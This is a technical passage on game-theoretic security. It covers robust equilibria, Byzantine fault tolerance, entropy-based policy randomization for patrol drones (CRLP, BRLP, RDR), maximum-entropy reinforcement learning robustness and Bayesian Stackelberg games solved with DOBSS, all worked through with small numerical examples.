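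*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) uses a bargaining example to show that resilience does not imply immunity. Several agents sit at a table. If all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who remain get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, since any agent who leaves, alone or in a group, drops from 2 to 1. But it isn't 1-immune, because a single departure reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

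If each of the other n − 1 agents leaves with probability q, an agent that stays has an expected payoff of 2(1 − q)^(n−1), compared with 1 for leaving. Staying is better if q is below 50 per cent with one other agent, below 7 per cent with ten others, and below 0.7 per cent with a hundred.

One immune solution is for everybody to leave. Each agent then gets 1 whatever the others do, and no coalition smaller than the whole group gains by staying. Leaving is also each agent's maximin strategy. As with the guard, protection against unknown aims lowers the agents' payoffs, here to half of what they could have had.

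Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) explain in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that k counts agents whose payoffs the others are presumed to know, while t counts agents who may be malicious or, as they prefer to see it, rational with payoffs that nobody else knows. The agents counted by t need not be hostile. Halpern mentions the file-sharing network Gnutella, where nearly 70 per cent of users shared nothing and the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Sharing was irrational on the usual assumptions about payoffs, but those hosts may have enjoyed it.

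Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is the case k = 1 and t = 0, but Halpern notes that a robust equilibrium need not exist for other values of k and t. For example, the two-site game has no (1,1)-robust equilibrium. If the attacker deviates from the game's only Nash equilibrium by always striking the records, the guard's loss rises from 5/6 to 10/3. The guard can protect itself with c = 1/6, but then the attacker would want to strike site 1 every time, and the guard would want to move there.

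One option is to tolerate some damage. In *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, Brenguier (2013) lets deviators lower the others' payoffs by up to an amount r. The equilibrium of the two-site game meets this condition if r is at least 2.5. For games that continue indefinitely, Brenguier shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a robust equilibrium exists if strategies may use both randomness and memory. If strategies cannot use randomness, or cannot use memory, an algorithm exists, though it may be slow.

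### Replacing a trusted mediator

Robust equilibria are easier to find if the agents can consult a mediator, a trusted outsider who collects their private information and tells each agent what to do. But a mediator may be hard to find and is an obvious target in a hostile setting. Abraham and his co-authors therefore asked when the agents can get the same result without one, by sending one another messages. The answer depends on the number of agents, n, and on what they know about one another's payoffs.

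If n is greater than 3k + 3t, the agents can always replace the mediator without knowing one another's payoffs. If n is greater than 2k + 3t, they can replace it if they know the payoffs of the k rational agents and have a punishment strategy, which leaves every agent worse off than in the equilibrium as long as all but at most k + t agents follow it. Abraham and colleagues proved that these limits are tight, meaning that below them talk cannot replace the mediator in some games, though it may still do so in others.

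| Rational deviators (k) | Deviators with unknown payoffs (t) | Agents needed, no payoffs known | Agents needed, with known payoffs and a punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 |

Knowing payoffs reduces the number of agents needed for each rational deviator from three to two. Every other deviator still requires three, because a threat deters only someone known to dislike the threatened outcome.

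The results assume that the agents act in step and that nobody can intercept their messages. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the other agents can't tell whether an agent has gone silent or its message is late. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) showed that more than 4k + 4t agents are then enough when payoffs are unknown, and more than 3k + 4t when payoffs are known and the agents can leave instructions to punish if the talk never ends.

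With cryptography, more than k + t agents are enough to replace the mediator, provided they accept a small error and already have a trusted system for verifying one another's signatures. Abraham and colleagues concede that this shifts trust from the mediator to the signature system, but argue that agents may find that system easier to trust.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

The number three comes from an older problem in computer science called Byzantine agreement. In this problem, n soldiers, one of them a general, must decide whether to attack or retreat, and up to t of them are traitors. All the loyal soldiers must reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the general's decision. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working correctly even if up to t of its parts behave in any way, including lying and conspiring.

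Agents that merely stop working are much easier to handle. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) gives a simple procedure for a version in which every soldier has a preference and at most t soldiers can crash. Each soldier tells all the others its preference, and for t more rounds each passes on everything it has heard. A soldier then attacks if it has heard that anyone wanted to attack. This works because news that first reaches a soldier in the last round must have come through t + 1 different soldiers. At least one of them did not crash and so told everyone. A traitor can defeat the procedure by falsely telling just one soldier in the last round that someone wanted to attack, so that soldier attacks alone.

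With three soldiers and one traitor, no procedure works unless messages carry signatures that the traitor can't forge. Suppose the general tells one soldier to attack, and the other soldier reports having been told to retreat. The first soldier can't tell whether the general or the other soldier is lying, so it has to obey in case the general is loyal. But if the general is the traitor, the other soldier may be in the same position with the opposite order, and one will attack while the other retreats. With t traitors among n soldiers, agreement without signatures requires n > 3t, which is also the threshold for replacing a mediator when k = 0. Abraham and colleagues derived several of their limits from the impossibility of variants of this problem.

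Four of the drones can therefore agree on whether a road is clear even if an attacker has taken over one of them, whatever the attacker wants. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about the attacker's abilities, namely that it can take over at most one of the four. If all four accept the same control key, an attacker who steals it controls all of them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

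## Randomizing behaviour when there is no model of the attacker

To find its maximin strategy, a defender has to know how much harm each possible attack would do. This may be impossible for the drones over a crisis region, because people on the ground may plan attacks that nobody on the team has thought of. Paruchuri and colleagues argued in 2006 that such attacks are harder to carry out if the attacker can't predict what a drone will do next. Their method makes the drone as unpredictable as possible while it still surveys the region acceptably well.

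Since their attacker knows the drone's policy and can estimate its current state, it can predict everything that the policy doesn't leave to chance.

### Why the best policy is predictable

The method plans with visit frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the drone is in state s and takes action a. Let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so, p(s, a, j) the probability that this leads to state j, and α_j the expected number of times that the drone starts in state j. The best plan solves a linear program:

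maximize Σ_s Σ_a r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ_a x(j, a) − Σ_s Σ_a p(s, a, j) x(s, a) = α_j for every state j, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equation for state j means that the drone acts there exactly as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b), which is the frequency of that action divided by the total for the state.

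If a linear program like this one has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the set of permitted solutions. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations. This program has one equation per state, and every state that the drone visits needs at least one positive variable. If the drone visits every state, each state therefore has exactly one positive variable, so the drone always takes the same action in the same state.

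### Entropy as a measure of security

Paruchuri and colleagues measure unpredictability by entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If an agent takes its actions with probabilities p₁, …, p_n, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is 0 when one action is certain and 2 bits when four actions are equally likely. If one action has probability 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.36 bits.

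Entropy has a direct meaning for an attacker who is trying to find out the agent's next action by asking yes-no questions. However cleverly it asks, the average number of questions can't be lower than the entropy. In the experiments of 2006, the attacker asks about one action at a time, starting with the most likely, and stops when the answer is yes or only one action is left. With the probabilities in decreasing order, it needs on average

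p₁ + 2p₂ + … + (n − 1)p_{n−1} + (n − 1)p_n

questions. That is 2.25 for four equally likely actions, and 1.5 for the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The paper attributes this to the Huffman procedure, an optimal way of choosing yes-no questions, but the formula does not always match that procedure. An attacker who may ask about groups of actions needs only 2 questions to identify one of four equally likely actions, because each answer can rule out half of those remaining. For eight, the attacker needs 3 questions, while the formula gives 4.4. The experiments therefore somewhat overstate how hard it is to predict an evenly randomized drone.

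A policy has a separate set of probabilities for every state. Weighted entropy adds up the entropies of the states, counting each in proportion to how often the drone is there:

H_W(x) = −(1 / Σ_j α_j) Σ_s Σ_a x(s, a) log( x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b) ).

Under this definition, a drone that can linger may have a high weighted entropy even when each of its decisions is easy to predict. Suppose that at each step it either hovers or leaves, and hovers with probability 0.99. An attacker who predicts "hover" will almost always be right, and the entropy of a single decision is only 0.08 bits. But the drone makes a hundred decisions on average, so the weighted entropy is 8.1 bits. A drone that hovers with probability 0.5 is much harder to predict at each step, but its weighted entropy is only 2 bits.

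In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018), Savas, Ornik and colleagues use a small example to show that the entropy of a decision process may have no maximum, because the agent can always increase it by lingering longer. They deal with this by limiting the expected time until the agent finishes its task. Another option is to maximize the entropy rate, the long-run average entropy per step, as in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022).

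### Maximizing entropy with a floor on reward

A drone that chose every action with equal probability would be hard to predict but would survey very little. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore set a minimum expected reward, E_min, and look for the most random policy that reaches it. They keep the constraints of the linear program, add the condition Σ_s Σ_a r(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ E_min, and maximize H_W(x) instead of the reward. Setting E_min to the highest possible reward rules out giving up any reward for randomness, while lowering it allows higher entropy.

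For example, an agent that makes a single choice among four directions, worth 100, 60, 0 and 0, earns 100 by always flying in the first and an average of 40 by choosing evenly. If the expected reward must be at least 85, the policy with the highest entropy takes the four directions with probabilities of about 72, 21, 3 and 3 per cent, for an entropy of 1.13 bits. It uses the second direction much more than the last two because choosing it gives up less reward.

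The floor applies only to the reward for surveying. The problem leaves out the harm an attacker might do, so a drone with a floor of 85 could still lose much more than 15 if someone shot it down.

In 2006, Paruchuri and colleagues wrote that weighted entropy is neither convex nor concave in the visit frequencies, which would mean that a computer might take a very long time to find the best policy or might stop at a worse one. They repeated this claim in a later paper and attributed it to the policy's probabilities being ratios of visit frequencies.

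They were mistaken about weighted entropy. It is concave, meaning that its value at an average is never below the average of its values. For example, if one plan passes through a state nine times and always turns left, and another passes through it twice, turning left once and right once, averaging the frequencies gives 5 left turns and 0.5 right turns. The weighted entropies of the two plans (with one start each) are 0 and 2 bits, and that of the averaged plan is 2.4, above the midpoint of 1. Maximizing a concave function under linear constraints is a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), a paper on training agents to copy demonstrations, proved that the same entropy formula is strictly concave in visit frequencies. Savas and colleagues later noted that the 2006 problem is a special case of a convex problem of their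 own.

The original objection does apply to additive entropy, a version that Paruchuri and colleagues also tried. This version weights every state equally, however often the drone visits it. In the example, the two plans have additive entropies of 0 and 1, but the averaged plan has only 0.44, below the midpoint of 0.5.

### Two faster methods

Paruchuri and colleagues believed that direct maximization was intractable, so they devised two methods that use only linear programs. Both start from a highly random policy, normally the uniform one, and require the solution to keep a share β of that policy's randomness.

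The simpler method is CRLP (convex combination for randomization). It maximizes reward subject to the condition that x(s, a) is at least β x̄(s, a) for every state and action, where x̄ holds the visit frequencies of the uniform policy. The solution turns out to be a plain mixture:

x_β = (1 − β)x* + βx̄,

where x* is the plan with the highest reward. To see why, set aside the required part βx̄ and call the remainder z. This remainder can't be negative, and it must satisfy the original flow equations scaled down by 1 − β. Choosing the best z is therefore the original problem on a smaller scale, and its solution is (1 − β)x*.

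The expected reward falls in a straight line as β rises, so the defender can calculate the β that exactly meets the floor. With Ē for the reward of the uniform policy and E* for the highest reward,

β = (E* − E_min) / (E* − Ē).

In the example with four directions, E* is 100, Ē is 40 and E_min is 85, so β is 15/60, or 0.25. The drone flies in the best direction with probability 0.75 + 0.25/4, about 81 per cent, and in each of the others with probability 6 per cent. This also earns 85, but the entropy is 0.99 bits instead of 1.13, because CRLP gives the same probability to the two directions worth nothing as to the one worth 60.

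With many states, CRLP has a further drawback. If a drone flying at random would pass over a worthless marsh twice per flight, then a β of 0.25 forces the drone to go there at least half a time per flight. The other method, BRLP (binary search for randomization), removes this requirement by changing the condition to

x(s, a) ≥ β π̄(s, a) Σ_b x(s, b),

where π̄ is the uniform policy. The drone now has to randomize only in the states it actually visits, and it can avoid the marsh. The reward no longer falls in a straight line, so BRLP searches for β. It starts at 1/2, solves the linear program, raises β if the reward is above the floor and lowers it otherwise, and repeats this until the reward is close enough.

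BRLP can also use partial knowledge of the attacker. If the defender is sure that nobody can attack in a certain state, BRLP can drop the randomness requirement there and use the best action. CRLP can't do this, because its formula requires x̄ to be a complete plan.

To compare the methods, Paruchuri and colleagues generated ten random problems, each modelling a drone's flight over 28 to 40 regions. From each region, an action could take the drone to any of four others, and the rewards and transition probabilities were random. BRLP was about seven times as fast as direct maximization of weighted entropy, which achieved 10 per cent more entropy on average. CRLP was four times as fast as BRLP but lost 18 per cent of the entropy. When the minimum allowed reward was half of the best reward, every method except CRLP reached the maximum entropy, which averaged 8.89.

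BRLP's speed advantage was much smaller when Savas and colleagues ran the methods again on a random problem with 200 states, in which the agent had to reach a target and avoid three unsafe states. Direct maximization of the 2006 objective took at most 155 seconds, and BRLP took at most 92. Much of the original sevenfold difference probably came from software that did not exploit convexity.

Savas and colleagues also improved the objective by maximizing the entropy of the agent's whole path instead of its actions, which accounts for randomness in the environment, such as wind. When the agent had to reach the target with probability at least 0.5, an observer needed about twice as many yes-no questions to follow it under their method as under BRLP.

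They also show that the uniform policy, which CRLP and BRLP use as their standard of randomness, is not always the most random. Suppose going right at a junction leads straight home, while going left leads to a second junction with two exits. Choosing evenly at both junctions gives the three routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Going left at the first junction two thirds of the time instead makes the routes equally likely and raises the entropy to 1.58 bits.

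### Randomizing a team

When several agents randomize, they can fail to coordinate. In *Increasing Security through Communication and Policy Randomization in Multiagent Systems*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues give an example in which two agents should play one of two pairs of actions, each pair with probability 1/2. If each agent tosses its own coin, their actions mismatch half the time. When both agents can see the full state of the world, a shared random device solves the problem. For example, two drones could take off with the same secret list of random numbers.

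The 2006 paper studies a harder case, in which two drones protect a road that passes through a left and a right region, one of which contains a landmine. Each drone can either take an unreliable sensor reading or shoot at one of the regions. They destroy the mine only if both shoot at the correct region at the same time. If they shoot at different regions, they damage the road and incur a large penalty. They can't communicate, so neither knows what the other has sensed or done. Even without an attacker, finding the best joint policy for such problems is generally far harder than planning for a single agent.

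The team method, RDR (rolling down randomization), starts with a good deterministic policy for both drones and gives up reward in steps. At each step it holds one drone's policy fixed and uses BRLP to randomize the other's. The planner treats the first drone as an unpredictable part of the second's environment. It includes the first drone's possible past readings and actions in the state and works out how likely each is, so it can avoid random choices that would too often clash with what the first drone does. The drones then swap roles. If the team may give up 10 per cent of its original reward in two steps, the first step randomizes one drone's policy while keeping 95 per cent of that reward, and the second randomizes the other's while keeping 90 per cent.

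Paruchuri and colleagues tested RDR on ten variants of the landmine problem. The table gives the average entropy when each drone makes two decisions. The computing time, in seconds, is in brackets.

| Reward kept | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.59 (0.67) | 0.74 (1.73) | 0.75 (3.47) | 0.75 (7.07) |
| 50% | 1.53 (0.67) | 2.52 (1.47) | 2.62 (3.4) | 2.66 (7.47) |

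Most of the benefit comes from adding a second step, presumably because a single step randomizes only one of the drones. Further steps mainly add computing time. With three decisions per drone and two steps, the entropy was 1.06 when the team kept 90 per cent of its reward and 3.62 when it kept half. Unlike the single drones, the team could not reach the maximum entropy even then.

The penalty for clashing limits how much a team can randomize. In one variant with a 70 per cent floor, cutting the penalty to a twelfth of its value raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53. The paper on communication tries to reduce the clashes themselves. One agent picks its action and decides whether to use scarce bandwidth to tell its partner. If it stays silent, the partner has to use the same probabilities whatever the first agent chose. This helps only if the attacker can't read the messages, which the authors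 assume.

### Entropy compared with the guaranteed value

To check that entropy improves security, Paruchuri and colleagues counted how many yes-no questions an attacker needed to identify an agent's actions. The number rose with entropy. For single drones, an entropy of 8 required about 9 questions in total over the states. The test is weak because both numbers measure how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities, and Shannon's bound already links them. The experiment also did not simulate any damage by an attacker.

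The example of the guard with two sites shows how weakly unpredictability can be related to damage. The defender still values the records at site 2 at 5 and the contents of site 1 at 1.

| Probability of guarding site 1 | Entropy in bits | Expected loss if site 1 is attacked | Expected loss if site 2 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
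| 2/3 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

The even split has the highest entropy, but if the attacker targets the records, the defender loses 5/2 on average, three times the 5/6 that the maximin strategy guarantees. Even a perfectly predictable guard who never leaves the records office can't lose more than 1. The even split does better than maximin against an attacker who prefers site 1, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can't assume this preference. A defender who knows its own losses and can list the attacks should use that information.

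A defender that has no idea which actions are dangerous to reveal has no reason to protect one more than another. Suppose that an attacker who correctly guesses a drone's direction can shoot it down, and that the loss is equally bad whichever direction the drone takes. The attacker will guess the most likely direction, so the maximin plan makes all directions equally likely, which also maximizes entropy.

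Even in this symmetrical case, the two measures can rank other policies differently. A drone that chooses evenly between two directions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a single guess succeeds half the time. If it instead chooses among four directions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy rises to 1.36 bits, but a single guess succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Entropy is the better measure if the attacker can keep asking questions, and the highest single probability is better if it gets only one guess.

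A more precise link between entropy and maximin comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes

expected reward + α × entropy,

where α sets how much randomness is worth. This is the same trade-off as with a reward floor. In the example with four directions, an α of about 32 (with natural logarithms) produces the policy that earns 85.

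*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) showed that this objective is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which an adversary chooses the rewards. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) described exactly which rewards the adversary may choose. For one decision with α = 1, the adversary can lower the reward of each action a by an amount d(a) if the sum of exp(d(a)) over the actions stays within a limit. If the limit equals the number of actions, n, the adversary can lower the policy's expected reward by at most log n − H, where H is the policy's entropy in natural logarithms.

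With two actions, an agent that always takes the same one can therefore lose log 2, or about 0.69. An agent that chooses evenly loses nothing, because under this limit the adversary can't lower the reward for one action without raising the reward for the other by at least as much. So the maximum-entropy policy is a maximin strategy, but against an unusually constrained adversary. A burglar at the records office doesn't have to compensate the owner at site 1, which is why the even split performs so badly in the two-site game.

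### Attackers who know less

Paruchuri and colleagues claim that a weaker attacker in general only makes the agents more secure. To test this, they gave the attacker a copy of the policy with the wrong probabilities for two actions in every state, and averaged the results over 50 such copies. The attacker never needed fewer questions than with the correct policy, which their way of counting guarantees. For example, if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an attacker who asks about an unlikely action first and the likely one second needs 2.1 questions on average instead of 1.5. The order doesn't matter if all actions are equally likely, and in the experiments the errors did stop having an effect when the single drones reached maximum entropy.

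The claim fails for damage, as the example of the attacker who watched the guard for four days showed at c = 2/3. Choosing the plan with the highest entropy doesn't solve this. At c = 1/2, an attacker who values the sites at 4 and 2 and knows the coverage attacks site 1, and the defender's expected loss is 0.5. If the attacker instead estimates the coverage from four days of watching, it has a 5/16 chance of seeing the guard at site 1 on at least three of them, in which case it overestimates the coverage there and attacks the records. The expected loss rises to 1.125.

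The claim does hold if the attacker's gains are exactly the defender's losses, because better information can then only help the attacker do more damage. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* that when the payoffs are not opposed in this way, leaked information can sometimes benefit the defender.

### Combining entropy with known payoffs

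Xu and colleagues use entropy for a narrower purpose. Their defender knows enough about payoffs to calculate how often to guard each target, but does not know what the attacker might see on the day. It first calculates these frequencies as if the attacker would see nothing, then chooses the most random (highest-entropy) way of achieving them.

Imagine two guards and four sites, each of which should have a guard half the time. The guards could toss one coin and go either to sites 1 and 2 or to sites 3 and 4. An attacker who sees a guard at site 1 then knows that sites 3 and 4 are empty. If the guards instead choose evenly among all six pairs of sites, the coverage is the same, but an attacker who sees a guard at site 1 knows only that each of the other sites has a guard with probability 1/3. The entropy of the first plan is 1 bit and that of the second is 2.58. Some information always leaks,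 because a guard at one site can't be at another. (With one guard and two sites, the coverage settles the whole plan and leaves no room for this kind of improvement.)

Conventional algorithms make the problem worse because they save computing time by using few different plans. For a simulated air marshal problem with 100 targets, a standard algorithm used 53 plans on average. Xu and colleagues drew 100,000 plans from the maximum-entropy strategy, and nearly all were different. In a simulated wildlife park with nine cells, rangers using this strategy did almost as well against poachers who could watch six cells at the start of the day as against poachers who could watch none.

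Xu and colleagues compared the maximum-entropy plan with one tailored to a specific leaking target, using simulated zero-sum games with 20 targets and 6 patrollers. The tailored plan did better when the defender knew which target was leaking. It did worse when the defender was wrong about which target was leaking, or when nothing leaked and the attacker had tricked the defender into believing that something did.

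Finding the maximum-entropy strategy is intractable in general, though fast algorithms exist for some cases, such as parks with two patrollers. The evidence that the strategy limits damage is mostly experimental. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) left open whether an earlier entropy-based method provably always comes close to the best possible plan.

In their later paper, Paruchuri and colleagues give the defender a partial model of its attackers. The defender then solves a Bayesian game, using an algorithm called DOBSS, instead of relying on entropy alone.

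### Robustness in reinforcement learning

An attacker may also change the environment, for instance by blocking a road. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied whether randomness learned in advance protects an agent against such changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle that was absent during training. An agent trained only for reward always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A maximum-entropy agent, trained to act randomly as well as to earn reward, had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

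They also proved a guarantee for changes in the environment's transition probabilities. The adversary's total change is limited, but it can make a few large changes or many small ones, and the guarantee covers a limit at least as large as the policy's total entropy. However, to get the guarantee for one reward function, a designer has to train the agent on a more pessimistic one, which is roughly the logarithm of the reward, plus a bonus for states whose outcomes are hard to predict. The designer may need a good model of the environment to calculate this. The experiments showed robustness only when the weight on entropy was fairly large.

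Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's robustness depends on the kind of randomness it is rewarded for. Rewarding random actions tends to produce small variations around one main route, so a wall across that route can still stop the agent. Rewarding state entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its visits over many places, encourages it to learn several routes. In simulated mazes, agents trained with state entropy did much better when a large wall blocked part of the maze, but agents rewarded only for random actions did slightly better when small obstacles were scattered everywhere. The 2006 method may therefore use the wrong kind of randomness for a drone whose enemies might close off a whole valley.

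State entropy is harder to estimate because it depends on where the agent goes over many runs. With only a few runs per estimate, its advantage shrank or disappeared. With just one, an agent can score highly by always taking the same long detour, which visits many places but is predictable.

Ashlag and colleagues also proved that no entropy bonus can fully account for changes in dynamics. If every action in every state earns the same reward, changing the dynamics has no effect on the total, so a correct bonus would be zero. But entropy depends only on the policy and the original dynamics, not on the rewards, so it will usually not be zero. They also showed that an agent trained with an entropy bonus can do arbitrarily worse than an ordinary one in its unluckiest runs, because the bonus gives it no reason to avoid risky routes.

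Penalties for failure can reduce that problem. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combined them with an entropy bonus and found that agents could operate safely under stronger disturbances to their actions than they had experienced in training. The designer must still know what counts as failure, which is part of the knowledge about harm that the 2006 method was designed not to need.

Other recent methods optimize for an explicit worst case. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) trains an agent for the worst environment within a set distance of its training environment. This kind of training requires a definition of distance and a limit on how far the attacker can go, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The result is again a maximin strategy, and it protects the agent only against attackers who stay within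 that limit.

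## Bayesian games: a probability for each type of attacker

A defender often has some idea of who might attack. In the earlier case, some thieves value site 2 at 3 because they have found a buyer for the records. We call these thieves commissioned and the rest, who value it at 2, ordinary. The owner can't tell which kind will come on a given day, but believes that a thief is commissioned with probability p.

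Games like this long gave theorists trouble because they seem to lead to an infinite regress. If neither side knows the other's payoffs, the guard's choice depends on what the guard believes about the thief's payoffs, on what the guard thinks the thief believes about the guard's payoffs, on what the guard thinks the thief thinks the guard believes, and so on.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, avoided the regress by treating ignorance of payoffs as ignorance of a chance event. Before anyone acts, an imaginary lottery draws a type for each player, which determines the player's payoffs and what the player knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the lottery's probabilities, called the prior. Every player's beliefs about the others follow from the prior and its own type, so the regress no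 longer has to be analysed. The players are like card players who know the rules and the deck but not one another's hands, and game theory already had methods for analysing such games.

The same device covers unknown actions. Harsanyi pointed out that a player who lacks an action behaves exactly like one who has it but would get a terrible payoff from using it. For example, the owner may suspect that some thieves can strike both sites on the same day. The model gives every thief the action "strike both" and makes its payoff hugely negative for those who can't do it. If a share r of thieves can strike both and the rest are ordinary, the expected loss for c up to 2/3 is

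(1 − r)(1 − c) + r(1 + 4c) = 1 − c + 5rc.

The owner should therefore keep c = 2/3 if r is below one fifth, and leave the guard at site 2 if r is higher. This only works for actions the owner has thought of.

### Equilibrium and commitment with several types

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of every player plays a best response to the strategies of the other players' types, given the prior. It extends Nash equilibrium to Bayesian games and likewise assumes that everyone moves without seeing what the others do.

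In the two-site game, the guard is willing to randomize between the sites only if one attack in six falls on site 2. If fewer than a sixth of thieves are commissioned, all of them go to site 2, and enough ordinary thieves join them to bring its share of attacks to one sixth. The ordinary thieves must then be indifferent between the sites, so c = 2/3. If more than a sixth are commissioned, the commissioned thieves must be indifferent instead, so c = 4/7. The defender's expected loss is 5/6 in both cases.

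If the thieves can watch the guard first, this is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender commits to one mixed strategy, and each type responds to it in its own way. At c = 2/3, ordinary thieves go to site 1 (by the tie-breaking rule) and commissioned thieves go to site 2, so the expected loss is

(1 − p)/3 + 10p/3 = 1/3 + 3p.

At c = 4/7, both types go to site 1 and the loss is 3/7. Values of c between the two are never best, because the commissioned thieves would still go to site 2. The two plans are equally good when 1/3 + 3p = 3/7, which gives p = 2/63, or about 3 per cent.

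| Share of commissioned thieves | Coverage in Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Expected loss | Best commitment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2/3 | 0.83 | 2/3 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 2/3 | 0.83 | 4/7 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 4/7 | 0.83 | 4/7 | 0.43 |

The threshold is so low because the owner loses far less by overestimating what the records are worth to a thief than by underestimating it. In this example, when a tenth of thieves are commissioned, an owner who could recognise each thief's type in advance would lose an average of 0.34 per attack, only 0.09 less than an owner who knows just the prior.

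Korzhyk and colleagues proved that Stackelberg and Nash coverage agree for a single known attacker, but the middle row also shows that they can differ when there are several types. With p at 10 per cent, the best commitment is 4/7 and the equilibrium coverage is 2/3. If the thieves are not watching, an owner who plays 4/7 is not playing an equilibrium strategy.

### The Harsanyi transformation

To solve a Bayesian game with methods made for ordinary games, one can merge all the types into a single attacker whose actions are complete instructions, such as "ordinary thieves go to site 1, commissioned thieves go to site 2". Each payoff is the average over types, weighted by the prior. This is called the Harsanyi transformation. With p = 0.1 and the defender's payoff first, the two-site game becomes:

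| | Both to site 1 | Ordinary to 1, commissioned to 2 | Ordinary to 2, commissioned to 1 | Both to site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard at site 1** | 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.3 | −4.5, 1.8 | −5, 2.1 |
| **Guard at site 2** | −1, 4 | −0.9, 3.6 | −0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

Conitzer and Sandholm published a method for solving such tables in 2006. For each column, a linear program finds the defender's best mix among those that make the column a best response, and the defender then uses the best of these mixes. In the first column, c can be at most 4/7 and the lowest loss is 0.43. In the second, c must lie between 4/7 and 2/3, and the lowest loss is 0.63. The third has no solution, because ordinary thieves prefer site 2 only if c is at least 2/3, and commissioned thieves prefer site 1 only if c is at most 4/7. In the last, c must be at least 2/3 and the loss is at least 3.33. The best plan is therefore c =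 4/7.

This is quick with four columns, but the number of columns is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of types. Ten types with ten actions each give ten billion columns. The method would have to solve ten billion linear programs, each with about ten billion constraints.

Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the best commitment in a Bayesian game is NP-hard, although it is easy when there is only one type of attacker. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none can. A better method can still make many practical cases manageable.

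### How DOBSS works

Paruchuri and colleagues published such a method, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), in 2008. It finds the exact optimum by solving one optimization problem, without building the large table.

Suppose first that there is only one type of attacker. Let x(i) be the probability that the defender takes action i, and let R(i, j) and C(i, j) be the defender's and the attacker's payoffs when the defender takes action i and the attacker takes action j. Let a be the highest expected payoff the attacker can get against x. The attacker responds optimally when no action gives it an expected payoff above a and every action it uses gives it exactly a.

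At least one best response is always a single action, so the attacker's choice can be written as a set of yes-or-no variables: q(j) is 1 if the attacker takes action j and 0 otherwise. Both conditions then fit into one line,

0 ≤ a − Σ_i C(i, j) x(i) ≤ (1 − q(j)) M for every j,

where M is a very large number. If q(j) is 1, the right-hand side is 0, so action j must give exactly a. If q(j) is 0, the right-hand side is so large that it has no effect.

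With several types, each type l gets its own payoffs R_l and C_l, its own choice q_l and its own best value a_l. The problem becomes

maximize Σ_l p_l Σ_i Σ_j R_l(i, j) x(i) q_l(j)

subject to the conditions above for every type, with Σ_i x(i) = 1 and Σ_j q_l(j) = 1. The defender's mix x is the same against every type, because the defender can't tell them apart.

This problem treats the types separately but has the same optimum as the full table. In the full table, the merged attacker's payoff for a complete instruction is Σ_l p_l Σ_i C_l(i, j_l) x(i), where j_l is the action that the instruction gives to type l. Each type's action affects only its own term in this sum, so an instruction maximizes the sum exactly when it gives every type a best response. The defender's expected payoff is also the same in both versions.

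The objective multiplies x(i) by q_l(j), which makes the problem hard for standard software to solve. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, z_l(i, j) = x(i) q_l(j), and adds constraints that make the new variables behave like the products. For each type, the z values sum to 1, and the values in each column j must sum to at least q_l(j). Exactly one q_l(j) is 1, so the column for that j holds all of the probability and the others hold none. A further constraint requires the probability of defender action i, Σ_j z_l(i, j), to be the same for every type.

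In the two-site game with p = 0.1, the solution for both types has 4/7 and 3/7 in the "attack site 1" column and zeros in the other. The best value a_l is 12/7 for both types.

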